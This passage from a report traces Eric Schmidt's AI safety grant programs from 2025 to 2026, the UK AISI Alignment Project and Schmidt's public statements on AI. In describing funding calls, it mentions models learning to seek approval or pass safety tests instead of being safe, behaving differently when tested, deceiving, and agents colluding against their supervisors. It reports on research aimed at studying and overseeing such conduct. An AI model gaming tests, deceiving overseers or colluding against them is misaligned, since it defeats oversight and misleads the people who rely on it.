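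His money could also have partly protected the program from changes at OpenAI. A co-funder with a continuing role could have kept the grantees in touch, renewed the best projects or published a report on the results after the team closed. There is no public evidence that Schmidt did any of this through the Fast Grants. Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 return, which lists the recipients, on 17 November 2025, twenty months after OpenAI's promised date for answering applicants.

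## Schmidt Sciences' own AI safety grants, 2025 and 2026

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to fund research in AI, astrophysics, biology, climate and other fields. On 11 February 2025, nine months after OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Schmidt Sciences announced grants for 27 projects under a new AI safety program called AI Safety Science.

### The AI Safety Science program

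The first round cost a little over $10 million. Schmidt Sciences wanted better methods for testing large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, so that the models would be less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused, according to its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The average grant was about $370,000, close to the $352,000 average of the Superalignment awards in OpenAI's tax return.

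The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks had been an AI2050 fellow, also offered grantees computing power. OpenAI offered access to its models through an API, which lets a researcher's software send a model thousands of questions and collect the answers. This is enough to test how a model behaves but does not expose its internal workings, so OpenAI's help suited testing better than interpretability.

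Schmidt publicly gave a reason for funding this program, which he had not done for the Fast Grants. He said there was a risk that AI systems "will act in ways that contradict human values and interests", but that this was not inevitable. In his Senate testimony in late 2023, he had worried mainly about people misusing AI. By 2025 he was citing misalignment as a risk, though one sentence in a press release is weak evidence of how much it mattered to him, and it does not explain the earlier gift. Michael Belinsky, who led the program, had a more practical reason. He thought philanthropists, AI companies and governments were all underfunding the field.

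The grantees held very different views of AI. Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec is a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about its dangers, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of inflated claims about the technology. Another grantee, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, sat on OpenAI's board. He planned to study why inputs that make one model misbehave often work on others, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*.

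Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board created a possible conflict of interest, because a director has duties to his company and Kolter's research could find faults in its products. Schmidt Sciences mentioned the seat in its announcement. Kolter had also been willing to embarrass OpenAI before he joined its board, publishing research in 2023 that exposed weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT and two competing chatbots.

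Schmidt Sciences later used the name Science of Trustworthy AI for what appears to be the same program. Under that name, Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study motivated reasoning in language models, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). In people, motivated reasoning means accepting weak arguments for a conclusion they already favor. Caliskan is studying when and why models do something similar, which matters for alignment because developers increasingly read a model's written reasoning to check its decisions. Schmidt Sciences also awarded $500,000 to a team at Ohio State University for AI safety research and $92,364 to another researcher there, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from TDAI, the university's data analytics institute.

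The first papers came out within a year. Schmidt Sciences' *2025 report publications* lists work from the program at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Acceptance there means reviewers thought the research was sound and new, but it is not yet evidence that any developer has used it to make a model safer.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences joined the Alignment Project, a grant program led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Schmidt Sciences (2025) put the planned funding at up to $20 million, with up to $1.3 million per project plus computing power. Other partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, in which Schmidt had invested. Schmidt Sciences did not announce its own contribution, so Schmidt's share is unknown, as it is for the 2023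 Fast Grants.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and funded 60. In UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute describes a process in two stages:

1. It assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101.
2. It worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

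At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded. The institute announced that total funding had grown to £27 million, but the first 60 projects may not have received all of it, because the institute planned to open another round that summer.

Many of the grantees came from outside machine learning, the field where OpenAI had looked for researchers new to alignment in 2023. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. For instance, they are studying whether developers could influence a system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

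LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, received a grant to develop "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Bengio was on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as was Kolter. The board's role was to guide strategy, and separate reviewers assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no say in LawZero's grant. But UK AISI should have explained in its announcement how it handled the conflict, and it did not.

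In February 2026 OpenAI joined the project with $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would let UK AISI fund more of the proposals its reviewers had already vetted, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. OpenAI had put its own paper first in 2023, but it now argued that the field needed outside ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", in case today's main methods stopped working as AI improved.

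### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

Schmidt Sciences offered much larger grants in 2026. Researchers could request up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. The nonprofit told applicants that it was most interested in the larger projects and wanted each team to pursue a few central questions in depth. The application deadline was 17 May.

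Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* details the call's three aims. The first is to understand and predict misalignment. Training can teach a model a substitute for the intended goal, such as winning the user's approval instead of being helpful, or passing safety tests instead of being safe. The substitute may work well in training but fail when conditions change.

The second aim is better tests and remedies. A good test should measure the property it is meant to, predict how the model will behave in real use, and stay reliable when developers train models to pass it. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Schmidt Sciences said it was unlikely to fund a new benchmark without a convincing argument that its results would be meaningful. It also wanted remedies that change what a model has learned, not just what it says.

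The third aim has the same subject as the Fast Grants. Schmidt Sciences asked for ways to oversee AI systems whose work people cannot check, which it noted researchers sometimes call "superalignment". Its questions included when a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system and where this fails, and it cited the Superalignment team's 2023 paper. Schmidt Sciences judged that most research on such oversight had been theoretical, but that models had become capable enough for useful experiments. One proposed method is to have two models debate a question in front of a weaker judge. Another is to break a hard task into parts that people can check.

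TDAI reported a separate call, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million, for methods to detect deceptive behavior in language models and steer the models away from it. These methods are similar to the "AI lie detector" that OpenAI mentioned in 2023.

### The multi-agent safety call

On 11 June 2026 Schmidt Sciences announced another call, for up to $10 million, on the safety of many AI agents acting together. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as buying goods or writing software. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents, built by different organizations, will soon negotiate and trade with one another. Schmidt Sciences' partners in the call were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government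 research funder.

Aligning each agent separately may not be enough, because agents could collude against the people supervising them, or one agent's mistake could spread through a network, even if each has passed its own safety tests. The funders therefore asked for realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents behave. They also wanted researchers to stress-test the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and to find ways to monitor large populations of agents.

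Grants ran up to $1 million over one or two years, and applications closed on 8 August. Schmidt Sciences managed the call, but the funders considered applications jointly, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. One criterion was that commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem without charitable funding. This was sensible because Google supported the call and could otherwise have used charitable money for research it needed anyway.

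Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the Trustworthy AI call for summer 2026, and the partners in the multi-agent call had promised theirs for autumn. In mid-November, the news on Schmidt Sciences' home page included 28 new AI2050 fellows and a $10 million award for research on AI and the humanities, but no results from either call. The page carries only selected items, and successful applicants may have heard privately.

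### Differences from the Fast Grants

| Program | Who runs it | Who selects | What AI companies supply | What is public about grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants (2023) | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI staff | Part of the money and contact with OpenAI's researchers | Institutions and amounts for about half the money |
| AI Safety Science (2025) | Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt Sciences | Access to OpenAI's models | Names, and some amounts from universities |
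| Alignment Project (2025) | UK AISI | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Money from OpenAI, and support from Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft | List of awardees |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (2026) | Schmidt Sciences | Its staff and outside reviewers | API credits from several developers | No results on its home page by mid-November 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety (2026) | Schmidt Sciences | The funders jointly | Support from Google DeepMind and Google.org | No results on its home page by mid-November 2026 |

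In 2023 Schmidt supported a program that an AI company ran. By 2025 his own nonprofit was choosing the projects, which is the clearest documented change. Disclosure is also better, because Schmidt Sciences' public directory, *Awardees*, lists the researchers by program.

Schmidt Sciences also keeps more control over ongoing projects than OpenAI did with its quarterly emails. It generally funds long projects through one-year gifts, and each renewal depends on progress and an annual report. This lets it stop funding work that is going badly, but it makes researchers more dependent on its approval. Schmidt Sciences makes exceptions, for example when a university must have several years of money in hand before it can hire a postdoctoral researcher.

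The Fast Grants look like an exception to Schmidt's usual practice. AI2050 had already been choosing and naming its own fellows since 2022. The collapse of the Superalignment team may have led Schmidt to keep AI companies at a distance, but neither he nor Schmidt Sciences gave that explanation when announcing the new programs.

Schmidt has also let companies take part in his grant programs. OpenAI supplied model access in 2025, and Google DeepMind, part of Schmidt's former company, can help choose the grantees of the multi-agent call. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is the best example of a company giving money without a role in choosing the recipients, but UK AISI ran that process, not Schmidt Sciences.

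The rules of the multi-agent call are also relevant to the suspicion that Schmidt favors research that doesn't threaten the industry. The funders excluded lobbying, which is routine because US law restricts what charities may do, but they also excluded research focused on advocating a specific policy or law. A researcher could therefore win a grant to show that networks of agents are dangerous, but not to argue for a law against them. That falls well short of suppressing bad news, and Schmidt Sciences explicitly asked for evidence of how models fail. But as in 2023, the money was for technical solutions.

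### Schmidt's public positions

In January 2025, Schmidt argued for both AI safety and faster AI development. He published an article in The Wall Street Journal about what Schmidt Sciences called the "pressing need for safety protocols" in AI. He also wrote in The Washington Post that the United States should invest in open-source AI to compete with the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025). His support for open-source AI was hard to reconcile with the fear of proliferation in his Senate testimony.

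His most ambitious statement on policy was *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper he wrote with Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The three opposed a congressional commission's proposal that the US government build superhuman AI in a project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. They thought rivals would sabotage the project to stop one country from gaining permanent dominance, and that if every government expected such sabotage, none would make the attempt. They called this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

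The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a country would have to strike first, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. A wrong estimate could start a conflict over a project that posed no threat. The scheme also fails if a country can hide its project or protect it from sabotage.

The strategy combined deterrence with competitiveness and nonproliferation, the last modeled on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2022 Schmidt had put beating China first. He now rejected a race for total dominance but still wanted America to compete. In September 2025 he warned that American technology workers would have to sacrifice work-life balance to keep up with China's long hours, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns U.S. tech workers*.

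Schmidt continued both to warn about AI and to promote it in 2026. According to The Singju Post's (2026) summary of a March interview, he discussed the race with China and AI systems that improve themselves, and called for human values and political will to guide the technology. In July he joined more than 200 economists and technology leaders in warning that AI could reshape the world economy (Sunil, 2026, *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*). But he told graduates at the University of Arizona that "the rocket ship is here" and urged them to get on, while some of them booed. In October he said that a company with 10,000 employees probably had a couple of thousand it didn't need, and should find a legal and humane way to let them go (Fore, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*).

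By November, Schmidt thought the AI industry was dwelling too much on its own dangers. "We talk about all the negatives without talking the positives", he told Axios, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*. In that article, Eric Hal Schwartz replied that people had used AI themselves and could value its benefits while disliking its effects.

The objection to this combination is that the faster companies develop powerful models, the less time researchers have to make them safe. Schmidt encourages fast development and profits from it, while also paying for safety research. The initial round of AI Safety Science grants cost about 0.015% of the $66 billion fortune that Fore reported.

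Schmidt came closest to an answer when he launched the program, saying that such efforts could help build a future in which AI benefits everyone, with safeguards "that protect us from harm". On this view, safety research allows development to continue, so the two causes belong together. A supporter could add that slowing down in America would not slow China, and that funding safety during a race is better than not funding it.

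That answer depends on safety research keeping up, which Schmidt Sciences has doubted. In July 2025 the nonprofit wrote that the study of AI safety had "not kept pace" with the models, and in its 2026 agenda it called current alignment techniques insufficient. If both judgments are right, larger grants would help, but so would more time. Most of Schmidt's public statements in 2026, however, were about adopting AI quickly.

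He does accept one limit. Asked what people should do if AI became too advanced for them to understand, he answered "turn it off", according to dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (September 2026), a Bosnian news report, though the remark may be older. The Superalignment team had instead assumed that people would keep using such systems. Schmidt's rule is safer if everyone follows it, but in a race, a developer that turned off its best system would fall behind any competitor that did not. The sabotage he proposed in 2025 is a dangerous way to make competitors comply.
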